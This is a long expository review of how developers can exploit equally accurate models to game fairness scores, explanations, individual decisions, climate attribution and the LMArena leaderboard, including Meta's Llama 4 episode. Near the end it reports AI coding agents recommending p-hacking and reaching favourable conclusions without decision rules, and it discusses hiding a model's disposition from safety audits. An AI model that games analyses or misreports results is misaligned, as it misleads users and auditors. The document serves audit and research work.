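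Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much such a search improves accuracy, not fairness. The study used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Across 1,965 datasets, reporting the best of ten seeds instead of the average raised the AUC of random forests by 0.016, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing, because its training reaches the same answer whatever the seed.

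Roth also reports a much larger figure for the best of ten seeds, 0.045, from a separate experiment, and does not reconcile the two. The smaller figure is safer to rely on because its experiment reports each algorithm separately and tests several numbers of seeds. Neither figure measures how many points a developer could cut from a fairness gap.

More data reduces the gain. In another of Roth's experiments, the advantage from picking the best of ten seeds fell from 0.059 with 2,000 records to 0.007 with 5,000. Roth expects the advantage to shrink with the square root of the sample size, which would have reduced it only to about 0.037. The two sizes used different groups of datasets, which may explain part of the drop, so an auditor should not treat 5,000 records as a safe size. Fairness scores need even more caution because the error in a gap between groups depends heavily on the size of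 the smaller group. A dataset of 5,000 people with 200 from a minority gives a precise AUC but a noisy gap.

Roth assumes that all seeds lead to models with the same true AUC, which would make any advantage from choosing among them luck. Roth does not test this assumption, and it may not hold for fairness, since the seed clearly mattered for D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated images. If seeds also produce real differences in fairness, picking the best one gives the bank a somewhat fairer model as well as an inflated score.

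### Choosing the measure

Testing on fresh data removes luck from a score, but it can't show differences that the score doesn't measure. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank for loans, and 50 people in each group would repay. The bank can choose between two models.

| | Model P | Model Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men approved, out of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Women approved, out of 100 | 50 | 50 |
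| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Men refused who would have repaid, out of 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Women refused who would have repaid, out of 50 | 10 | 20 |

The models are equally accurate, and neither has a gap in approval rates. But model Q rejects 40% of the women who would have repaid and none of the men who would have. If the auditor checks only accuracy and approval rates, Q passes. It will also pass on a fresh sample of any size, because the difference between P and Q is stable and not due to chance.

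A bank that has already settled on model Q can get the same result by choosing which measure to report. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, showed that choices about a model's design and evaluation can give one model very different fairness scores, which allows someone to "hack" the measure. Without a second model, the bank can try several reasonable ways of scoring model Q and report one that it passes.

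For example, Zhang and Chu audited a language model's predictions of whether people in a Californian census survey had a job. They set a limit of 5 points for the gaps between men and women and calculated the gaps twice, first counting every record equally and then weighting the records to represent the wider population.

| Gap between men and women (points) | Every record counts equally | Records weighted to represent the population |
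| --- | --- | --- |
| Share predicted to be employed | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Error rates (larger of two gaps) | 5.2 | 3.5 |

All four cells use the same model and predictions, but only one result is a pass. A company could easily defend choosing the measure and weighting that produced it, since both are standard.

Developers can also choose the numerical settings used to run a model. When Zhang and Chu ran the same language model with less precise, 8-bit numbers, both unweighted gaps fell below 5 points, but the model also predicted employment for 54% of people instead of 45%. When they compared the two versions at the same number of positive predictions, the first gap was 5.4 points, so the 8-bit version failed that test again. They do not conclude that the 8-bit version is fairer, but they warn that a company could look for settings under which its model passes.

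One answer is multiverse analysis, the method Simson and colleagues used, in which the auditor scores the model under every reasonable combination of choices and reports the full range of results. In the employment example, the report would show all four gaps, so a reader could see that the model passed only one of the four tests. Zhang and Chu propose a version for numerical settings, in which the auditor lists the acceptable settings before scoring the model. If the company wrote the list, it could leave out any setting under which its model scored badly.

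Someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable and how many of them a model must pass. Almost every model might fail a very long list, while a short one gives the company back some of its freedom. The range also covers only the measures on the list. If the list includes accuracy and approval rates but not error rates, model Q still passes.

### Choosing the explanation

An auditor who asks how a model works faces the same problem, because a company can choose its model for the explanation that comes with it. In X-hacking, unlike fairwashing, that explanation describes the model the company actually uses. But the company leaves out that equally good models would have had different explanations.

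In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) tested how easily such a search succeeds. They used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs to show how much each one contributed. For each of 23 public datasets, they trained an ordinary random forest and noted its most important input. They then ran a standard automated tool for an hour, which tried many ways of preparing the data and many types of model. They looked for models that were more accurate than the random forest and for which that input was not among the three most important.

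In about a third of the datasets, they found no such model. In roughly another third, almost every more accurate model ranked the input below the top three. A company would hardly need to search in those datasets, and the random forest's explanation was the unusual one. The remaining datasets are the most worrying for an auditor, because some good models gave the explanation a company would want and others did not.

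A second search looked for accuracy and the wanted explanation together. It succeeded within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets and took less than six minutes on 14 of them. Sharma and colleagues also ran longer searches on the four most important inputs in each dataset, trying to make each look as unimportant as possible. For 20 of the 92 inputs, they found no acceptable model in 12 hours.

These results depend on a generous definition of an acceptable model. A model only had to match or beat a random forest with default settings, which may perform well below the best available model. An auditor who required accuracy within 1% of the best model found would leave a company fewer models to choose from.

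The search can also reverse the direction of an effect. On a heart disease dataset, several models were more accurate than the random forest and showed the opposite relationship between height and the disease. An analyst could publish any of them as evidence about height without mentioning the others.

A developer can change a model's explanation without changing its accuracy when the inputs overlap. In simulations by Sharma and colleagues, two inputs carried much of the same information, and a model could rely on either one without losing accuracy. It still needed any input that carried information the others didn't. If all the inputs are independent, nobody can change the explanation without changing the accuracy. An auditor can therefore check how well the other inputs predict a sensitive one. If a bank's data on occupation and working hours largely reveal an applicant's gender, a model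 may give gender little weight and still treat women much as it would if it gave gender more weight.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that auditors run their own automated search for models and plot the explanations of all the good ones they find. If the company's explanation lies far from the rest, the auditor has reason to ask how the company arrived at it. The auditor needs the raw data and enough computing power to do this, and the search may miss models that a specialist would sensibly try. An unusual explanation could also come from an honest developer with an unusual method. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice.

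A company can even choose between explanations of a single model. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed the decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that tells a woman she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but the lender doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change as few facts as possible, so by its own rule it should have given her that explanation.

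Hinns and colleagues count an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the best available under the company's real rule for ranking explanations. They simulated a company that explained an income model's predictions but avoided any explanation involving sex, marital status or relationship to others in the household. They considered what an auditor could detect at each of three levels of access.

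With full access to the code, seeds and stated rule, the auditor can regenerate the candidate explanations and check whether the company gave the best one. When the rule was to change the person's details by the smallest total distance, this check exposed the company. When the rule was to change the fewest details, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and 8 in the first 100. Many explanations tie under this second rule, so the company could often choose one that avoided the sensitive facts. At a discrepancy rate of 8%, a random sample of 10 cases would miss every discrepancy 43% of the time, and a sample of 50 would do so less than 2% of the time.

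An auditor with partial access might have the code but not the seeds. Hinns and colleagues generated explanations with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanation method, with and without the restriction on sensitive facts. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer details on average than the unrestricted ones, so an auditor who expected cherry-picked explanations to look worse would often be wrong.

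Detection is close to impossible if the auditor sees only the explanations. Hinns and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general if the company may have used any model, method and ranking rule. Knowing a limit on the model can help in rare cases. For example, if a bank says it uses a linear model but its explanations follow a pattern that no linear model could produce, part of its account is false.

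Even if auditors have full access, the company could look at all the candidate explanations first and then state a respectable rule that favours the one it wants. As with the selection of models, rerunning the code would not reveal this. Hinns and colleagues therefore want each industry to agree on common rules for generating and ranking explanations, and want policy to constrain the choice of seeds too.

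### When the search is the point

Advocates of less discriminatory algorithms want companies to train many models and use the fairest of those that are accurate enough, which looks very similar to d-hacking. Their case rests partly on the disparate impact doctrine in American law, which Black and colleagues described in 2024. The doctrine, whose foundations the Supreme Court laid in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, applies in areas such as employment and lending. The plaintiff must first show that a policy harms a protected group disproportionately. The company can then argue that the policy serves a legitimate business need. Even if it does, the company is liable if a less discriminatory policy would have met the same need.

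Model multiplicity makes that last step very important. If a bank could have used another model with the same accuracy and a smaller gap, it is hard to see what business need the larger gap serves. A bank that trains only one model still leaves the choice to the seed and the data split, and the applicants whom that model wrongly refuses bear the consequences. On this view, a rule that discouraged banks from comparing models would protect the audit but harm the people it is supposed to help.

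The example of ten models supports the advocates on this point, because the winner really was 0.7 points fairer than average even though the bank chose it with a noisy test. Better measurement would help both sides. If the measurement error fell from 2 points to half a point, the best of ten would score 1.7 points fairer than average and actually be 1.4 points fairer. The customers would gain twice as much from the search, and the bank's score would exaggerate the gain by only 0.3 points.

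Black and colleagues support using the differences between models to reduce unfairness, but they object to trusting the score that the search produces. They also point to evidence that training a model to satisfy a fairness rule can make its predictions more sensitive to small changes in training. A search among such models may therefore find larger apparent gains in fairness, more of which are due to luck.

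The search differs from gaming in what a bank claims about the model it picks. Intent is not a practical test for an auditor, because a careful bank and a cynical one may train the same ten models and pick the same winner, and a bank can exaggerate its fairness without meaning to. If the careful bank tests the winner again on new people and reports a gap of about 9.3 points, it has carried out the search that advocates want. If the cynical one reports the original 6.6, it has d-hacked, even though its customers get the same model.

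Courts have often required people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is statistically significant, and so unlikely to be due to chance. Black and colleagues argue that the law should extend this standard to the figures a company uses to claim that its model is fair. A record of the company's whole search would also show whether it passed over a fairer model. But the company has a reason not to keep such a record, because it might help someone sue.

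A second test would not settle the choice between models P and Q. Suppose a bank trains both, sees that neither has a gap in approval rates, and uses Q because it is slightly cheaper to run. The bank's reported figures are accurate and will also hold for new applicants. To object, an auditor would have to compare how often Q refuses creditworthy applicants from each group. The auditor would also need to know that P existed, because otherwise the bank could say that no equally accurate model would have treated women better.

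## The 2026 experiments on choosing among equally accurate models

An auditor who sees only the model a bank kept can't tell what the discarded models would have decided. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou and colleagues measured how much a developer could gain from this. They simulated a developer that trains thousands of models on the same data and keeps whichever one makes the decision the developer wants about a particular person.

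### Which audits would catch it

Chou and colleagues assume that the developer describes its work vaguely but doesn't lie outright. The table shows what they expect an auditor to catch.

| What the auditor receives | Editing | Selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents and the model's outputs | Passes | Passes |
| The above, and the right to query the model | Passes | Passes |
| The above, and the training data and code | Caught | Passes |
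| The above, and a search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

An auditor who retrains the model from its code and data can detect whether the developer edited it, but not whether the developer selected it from several models. To detect selection, the auditor needs a registered plan, which none of the laws that Chou and colleagues surveyed requires. The plan must also specify how the developer will choose among its models. For example, if a bank's plan commits it only to training 2,000 models and using one within 1% of the best, the bank can still pick whichever of those it likes.

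The table is based on reasoning rather than a trial with real auditors. Goyal and colleagues measured the value of extra access, but for three other tasks: estimating a fairness gap, spotting false answers and detecting lies by language models.

Editing is the more powerful method when the auditor can't see the code, because it can reverse almost any single decision of a sufficiently flexible model while barely changing its measured accuracy.

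### How many decisions could change

Chou and colleagues tested selection on four public datasets: HELOC (about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit), COMPAS, the Adult census income data and the German credit records. For each dataset, they first found a reference model, the one that an analyst with no stake in any individual would choose. They trained a moderate number of models and took the one with the lowest Brier score on validation data set aside for comparing models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For example, if a model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying and the applicant repays, the squared difference is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

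The team imitated a developer who would search harder because they had a stake in the decision about a particular person. They fitted between 2,398 and 2,782 models per dataset, using six types of model and varying the data cleaning, settings and seeds. A model was acceptable if its Brier score was at most 1% worse than the reference model's. Reach is the share of people in separate test data for whom at least one acceptable model reverses the reference model's decision.

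| Dataset | People tested | Acceptable models | Reach | Reach with more checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELOC | 1,899 | 56 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 563 | 275 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult | 9,761 | 90 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 200 | 26 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

A looser tolerance lets the developer reverse far more decisions by choosing among acceptable models. At 5%, the share it could reverse was 61.9% for HELOC, 75.8% for COMPAS, 18.3% for Adult and 68.5% for German credit. A stricter tolerance helps only sometimes. At 0.1%, no model in the larger HELOC search was acceptable, so the developer could reverse no decisions. But 12 German credit models still passed, and the developer could reverse 41.5% of decisions by choosing among them.

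Reach was higher in the smaller datasets. One reason may be that the Brier score is less precise when there are few people to test. The German validation data covered only 200 people. Suppose the best Brier score on them is 0.16, so that a 1% tolerance allows an increase of 0.0016. If a model lowers one good applicant's chance of repaying from 70% to 30%, that person's squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.49, and the average over 200 people rises by 0.002. The prediction for a single applicant can therefore determine whether a model is acceptable, and testing on a different 200 people might well have produced a different set of acceptable models. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from that of how hard the outcome is to predict.

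The last column of the table adds four checks. An acceptable model also had to have a good AUC and pass two tests of calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of repaying should repay. Finally, its ratio of favourable decisions between the least and most favoured groups could not be significantly worse than the reference model's. The team skipped this last check on HELOC, which has no data on protected groups.

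On HELOC and Adult, the AUC check accounted for almost all of the reduction in reach. On German credit, the calibration checks reduced reach the most, and removing them raised it by 9.5 points. A check on groups fails to protect an individual because one decision barely changes a group's results. If a bank refuses one more woman out of 100, the approval rate for women falls by one point, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance.

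### One person at a time

Reach is close to what Marx and colleagues call ambiguity, except that it covers only the models that a search found. In the German data, 97 of the 200 people could each get a different decision from at least one of the 26 models. Those reversals may be spread across different models, and Chou and colleagues don't report the largest number that any single model reversed. It follows only that some model reversed at least four, because 26 models with three reversals each would cover no more than 78 people.

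The distinction matters to an auditor worried about a whole group. A bank that wants to refuse many creditworthy women needs one model that refuses them all, and reach is weak evidence of whether such a model exists. On COMPAS, for example, Marx and colleagues found that discrepancy, the most predictions one model could change, was less than half of ambiguity.

Reach also counts reversals in both directions, but an insurer that only wants to turn approvals into refusals can't use models that do the opposite. The developer has to know whose decision it wants to change before it picks a model, which is possible for someone who is already suing but not for a stranger who will apply next year. The figures are therefore most relevant to disputes about a past decision, in which the company bases its case on a new model.

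### Calibration as another choice

The decisions a developer can most easily change are usually those for people near the decision threshold. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, trained up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets and kept those with an AUC within 5% of the best. The models almost always agreed where their average confidence was above 90%. Near the 50% threshold, between half and four-fifths of the other models disagreed with the best one.

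A small adjustment can change the decision for people in that range, and developers often make one when they recalibrate the model's probabilities after training. If this raises an applicant's predicted chance of repaying from 48% to 52%, a refusal becomes an approval. Two of the three methods that Cavus tested keep applicants in the same order, so they would also approve everyone who was between 48% and 50%. An auditor who compared approval rates before and after the adjustment might notice the extra approvals.

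In five of the nine datasets, the original probabilities were poorly calibrated, and recalibration made the models agree more. In two others, with 1,000 and 1,319 people, the models were already well calibrated, and recalibration increased both their calibration error and their disagreements. Cavus suggests that flexible recalibration methods overfitted because they had only 200 to 264 people to learn from. This is plausible but unproven, and a third dataset of similar size did not clearly show the same effect.

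Cavus warns that a developer could choose a calibration method to get a particular decision, but does not simulate a developer doing so. Chou and colleagues included four calibration options in their search, one of which left the probabilities unchanged, but they don't report how much of the reach came from the choice of calibration.

Cavus also cites Chou and colleagues as independent support but reverses their result. They found that reach on the German data rose by 9.5 points when they removed calibration checks, whereas Cavus says it rose when they added them. Checking a model's calibration therefore reduced the room for selection, though recalibrating the model may increase it in a small dataset.

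The software that builds the models also affects how many near-equal models there are and how much they differ. Cavus used only H2O, a tool that trains and compares models automatically. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared H2O with a similar tool, AutoGluon, on 28 datasets. H2O produced fewer near-equal models, but their predictions and explanations differed more. The team capped H2O at 20 models because of memory problems, which may partly explain the smaller sets. Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that a developer with few near-equal models had little to choose from.

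### Choosing an estimate of climate damage

Individual differences tend to cancel out in averages, so Chou and colleagues tested whether averages over many cases are safer than single decisions. They used records of 17,910 days of wildfire in California between 2003 and 2020. On 380 of those days, a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. They asked how much of this extreme growth climate change had caused, which could matter in a lawsuit against a company over its carbon emissions.

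The method comes from *Climate warming increases extreme daily wildfire growth risk in California* (2023). A model learns from present-day weather to predict extreme growth, and then predicts it again for the same days with the temperature and dryness of a pre-industrial climate. The attributable share is

1 − p₁ / p₀

where p₀ is the observed rate of extreme growth today and p₁ is the average predicted rate in the pre-industrial climate. The reference model gave 0.32. In other words, it predicted about 258 extreme days without climate change and attributed the other 122 to it.

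The team then searched 3,200 candidate models for those with a Brier score within 1% of the reference model's.

| Acceptable models | Lowest share | Highest share | Extreme days attributed to climate change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score only | −0.11 | 0.48 | −42 to 182 |
| With more checks | 0.01 | 0.32 | 4 to 122 |

A negative share means that climate change made extreme growth less likely. The extra checks ruled out negative shares, but a defendant could still choose an estimate near zero. The checks helped the other side less, because no remaining model gave a higher share than the reference model.

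The checks also required some judgement. Every wildfire model, including the reference model, would have failed the AUC rule from the earlier experiment, so the team loosened the rule. An auditor would face the same difficulty, and a developer could try to argue for whichever threshold allowed its model to pass.

An earlier paper, *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (Chou, Zeger and Huynh, 2025), compared five types of model and a combination of them on the same fires. On 67% of the extreme days, the models disagreed about the direction of climate change's effect, but they all agreed on the direction of its average effect. Chou, Zeger and Huynh therefore recommended relying on averages. However, the larger search in 2026 found models that reversed the direction of the average effect too.

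Results for single days remained easier to manipulate. For 89% of the extreme days, at least one acceptable model reversed the direction of the effect, or 72% with the extra checks. A court may ask whether climate change was more likely than not responsible for an event, which corresponds to a share above 0.5. At least one acceptable model gave such a share for 69% of the extreme days, or 36% with the extra checks.

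An opposing expert could compare a suspicious estimate with published ones. The 2023 study found that warming had increased extreme growth by 25% (range 14% to 36%), which corresponds to an attributable share of 0.20 (range 0.12 to 0.26). Chou, Zeger and Huynh estimated 0.175 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.27). A defendant's figure of 0.01 would stand out, but so would the reference model's 0.32, which nobody had chosen in bad faith. Chou and colleagues give no example of a litigant selecting a model this way, and they concede that it may be impossible to tell how often it happens.

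The average can move so far because nobody observed the pre-industrial fires. The Brier score measures the models' accuracy only in today's climate, and models that do equally well in it can differ in another climate, just as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers differed on pixelated images. The wildfire case is closer to a safety test than the loan decisions are, because a safety auditor also has to judge how a model will behave in conditions the test didn't cover.

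The parallel between reversing a loan decision and hiding a disposition from a safety audit is limited. To reverse one loan decision, a developer needs a model that gives a different answer to one input, which the developer knows in advance. A disposition, such as a willingness to deceive users, affects a model's behavior in many situations, and an auditor can test for it in several of them. To hide it, a developer would need a model that behaved well in all the tests and badly elsewhere. We can't infer from Chou and colleagues' figures how common such models are, and they warn that language and vision models may behave differently from the models in their study, which learn from tables of data.

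### Getting two models to agree

If two equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person, an auditor could try to work out which is wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proposes a procedure called Reconcile. It finds a large group of people for whom one model's predictions are consistently higher than the other's, and compares both sets of predictions with the actual outcomes.

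For example, two models disagree about 100 loan applicants. Model A gives them a 70% chance of repaying on average, and model B gives them 40%. In fact, 60 repaid. Model B is further from the actual rate, so Reconcile raises its predictions for this group by 20 points. If the models still disagree too much, Reconcile lowers model A's predictions by 10 points. Each correction reduces a model's squared error, and the procedure repeats until the two models give similar predictions for nearly everyone.

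Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein also challenge the idea of multiplicity. They argue that if two equally accurate models disagree widely, the disagreement reveals how to improve at least one of them. In their view, multiplicity persists because developers restrict themselves to certain types of model, and a reconciled model may not belong to any of these types. They promise only that the models will mostly agree. The models may still be wrong when they do, and a few people will still get conflicting predictions.

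Reconcile works well when nobody is trying to abuse it. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it on pairs of similarly accurate models from five datasets, and the models' predictions quickly became almost identical.

Chou and colleagues tested it against a developer who picks the second model on purpose. For each person, they paired the reference model with the acceptable model that most strongly gave the opposite decision. They compared the results with those from choosing the second model at random from the acceptable models.

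| Dataset | Chosen partner: both models give the new decision | Chosen partner: models still disagree | Random partner: both models give the new decision | Random partner: models still disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELOC | 6.5% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 8.5% |
| COMPAS | 31.0% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Adult | 8.6% | 71.1% | 1.3% | 16.2% |
| German credit | 41.9% | 7.7% | 19.9% | 3.8% |

These percentages probably cover only people who would get a different decision from at least one acceptable model. In the main experiment, that group was 4.6% of people in the Adult data, so it is unlikely that 71% of everyone tested had disputed decisions.

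On three of the four datasets, Reconcile restored the original decision in more than half of cases, but on Adult it did so in only about a fifth. Part of the reason may be that it brings probabilities together, not decisions. Chou and colleagues let it stop once at most 2% of people in the data it was working on had predictions more than 5 percentage points apart. Predictions of 49% and 51% would therefore count as agreement, even though one means refusal and the other approval.

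The developer got the decision it wanted between two and seven times as often with a chosen partner as with a random one. A random partner often agrees with the reference model about the person from the start, leaving no decision to reverse, so this gap does not show that Reconcile favours dishonest models. Chou and colleagues include these cases deliberately, because finding a model that disagrees is part of what the developer gains from the search. An auditor should choose the second model or draw it at random, rather than accept one from a party to the dispute.

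Combining many models has the same weakness. Chou, Zeger and Huynh point out that a party to a lawsuit can choose which models go into the combination.

### When a coding agent does the searching

Selection may not require a dishonest developer. Chou and colleagues suggest that an AI coding agent could select or edit a model while trying to meet its user's goal. They did not test this, but other studies from 2026 have looked at how agents behave in statistical analysis, which allows a similar freedom to choose.

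*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help companies compare versions of a product. When users wanted a positive result, the agent sometimes recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The operators now check completed sessions for users' requests for p-hacking and the agent's proposals to do it.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers told two agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The estimates changed little. The share significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The first agent's conclusions changed much more than its estimates. In 12 of its 20 runs under these instructions, its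 plan gave no rule for deciding whether the evidence supported the hypothesis, and at least 10 of those 12 runs concluded that it did. Under ordinary instructions, nine of 20 plans lacked a rule, and only two of those nine runs concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis. An auditor who checked only the calculations might have found nothing wrong.

An agent has one advantage over a human analyst, which is that an auditor can rerun it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a replay method that detects selective reporting by an agent and corrects the p-values for it. The paper warns against relying on an agent's own caution instead, because agents that sometimes avoid p-hacking still give no statistical guarantee.

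## Llama 4 and the private testing of chatbot variants

Chou and colleagues' experiments used a simulated developer. In April 2025 a real developer, Meta, advertised a new language model with a score that a different version of the model had earned on LMArena, a public leaderboard of chatbots. Outsiders noticed within days that the two versions differed. Researchers then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the release.

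### How votes become a ranking

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now operates as Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain why the site doesn't simply count wins: a win against a strong chatbot should be worth more than a win against a weak one. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from pairwise contests, to find the scores that best fit all the votes. On LMArena's scale, the chance that chatbot A beats chatbot B is

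1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

where A and B stand for the two scores. A chatbot with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the time, and one with a lead of 17 points should win 52% of the time.

Every score also depends partly on luck, because different visitors would have voted differently. Singh and colleagues calculate that the standard error for evenly matched chatbots is about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. That is about 6 points after 3,000 votes and 11 points after 1,000.

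The method assumes that no score was chosen for being high. A developer breaks this assumption if it tests several variants and publishes only the best score, like a bank that reports only the smallest of ten fairness gaps.

### The version Meta tested and the version it released

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with weights that anyone could download. In its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* noted that the experimental version was in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

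Testers soon found that Maverick performed noticeably differently on other platforms, even with the instructions Meta recommended. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on April 8, LMArena responded that Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as LMArena expected, and should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

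That version came 32nd, the technology news site The Decoder reported on April 12. It ranked below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*. The drop of 30 places doesn't show how much the scores differed, because many chatbots can have similar scores. The experimental version's rank also depended partly on presentation. It fell from second to fifth when LMArena applied "style control", which tries to separate the content of an answer from its length and formatting.

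Meta replied that it experimented with many custom versions and that this one was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had not expressly forbidden customized models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But readers couldn't tell from the label that the score belonged to a model unavailable for download. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets.

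In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined Meta's generative AI organization.

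LeCun was a senior insider, but his account is probably not first-hand, because he had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. Fortune (2026) supports his account, reporting that Meta later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its scores on particular tasks. The LMArena entry remains the best-documented example because the public could see both versions ranked on the same test.

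### Twenty-seven private variants

LMArena lets developers test unreleased chatbots under code names. To find out who was doing this, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous chatbots who had made them. They attributed 27 chatbots on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images.

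A chatbot's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence, and for seven of Meta's 27 variants, Singh and colleagues had at most four such answers each. They also could not identify the makers of 14 other chatbots, so the true totals could be higher or lower. Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models on the leaderboard. But LMArena did not dispute the count in its detailed response to the study.

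The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 private variants before publicly listing one, which ranked second. This description matches Maverick. The researchers never saw the private variants' scores, so they can't say whether Meta listed the highest-scoring one or how much of Maverick's score of 1417 came from choosing among them. Some of the 27 may have been successive drafts that Meta would have discarded anyway.

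The team therefore estimated the advantage in two other ways. One was a simulation that drew the scores of a developer's variants from a bell curve centred on 1200 and recorded the highest. The first version of the paper reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. An appendix to the May 2025 revision gives a much smaller gain, but the main text still contains the old figure.

| Estimate | Variants tested | Gain in the best score (points) |
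| --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and colleagues, original simulation | 10 | about 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, revised simulation | 20 | about 50 |
| Singh and colleagues, identical variants with 3,000 votes each | 50 | about 18 |
| LMArena, 3,000 votes | 50 | about 11 |

The size of the gain depends mainly on how much the variants differ. For the best of ten variants to score 100 points above their average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would need a standard deviation of only about 27. If the variants are identical, the whole gain is luck, and the best of 50 gains about 14 points on average, which is close to LMArena's figure. The team's figure of 18 is slightly too high because it comes from an approximation that overestimates the gain.

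The second approach was a live experiment. In March 2025, the team entered two pairs of Cohere's own Aya Vision models in LMArena. One pair was two copies of the smaller model, and LMArena's organizers did not know they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other chatbots ranked between them. The other pair was two checkpoints of the larger model, and both had done well enough in Cohere's internal tests to be candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine chatbots between them.

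The larger pair is a practical example of model multiplicity. Cohere could have used its internal results to defend releasing either checkpoint, and the votes gave it a reason to prefer one. Singh and colleagues say that most developers finish training with several such candidates, which are similar overall but better at different tasks.

Private testing also gives the developer some of the prompts used in the test. When the team ran three variants at once instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. These prompts are useful because visitors repeat them, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. The team then trained a small model on several mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the leaderboard. With no leaderboard data in the mixture, the model beat a Meta model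 23.5% of the time. When leaderboard data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9% of the time, but its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

### LMArena's objections

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation was unrelated to its leaderboard, since the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. This is a fair criticism of the 100-point figure. The revised simulation also assumes a spread, and nobody outside the companies knows how much their real variants differ.

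LMArena also said that the identical copies' scores, 1069 (±27) and 1054 (+18/−22), were not meaningfully different. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 15 points apart about a third of the time. LMArena is right that the gap was ordinary noise, but a developer that reports only its best score benefits from that noise. If the scores of the two larger checkpoints were about as uncertain, their 38-point gap was more than twice its standard error, and at least part of it probably reflected a real difference between them.

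Its most important objection was that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a benchmark is meant to help developers find their best model. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each receives 3,000 votes. The winner should look about 42 points better than average, and about 38 of those points would be real. Most of the gain would therefore remain however many new votes were collected, although Singh and colleagues call all of it bias. The gain would still be unfair to a competitor that entered only one model, and it would show only that voters prefer the winner's answers.

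LMArena denied favouring large companies. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But developers can use such a policy only if they know about it, and Singh and colleagues had already reported that they found no private variants from academic laboratories and that Cohere had not tested any before their study.

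LMArena also rejected the training result, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts, and a language model rather than a person judges the answers. The experiment does show that training on the prompts helps a model answer similar ones, but it doesn't measure how many points the model would gain on the live leaderboard.

### Two faults and the rules against them

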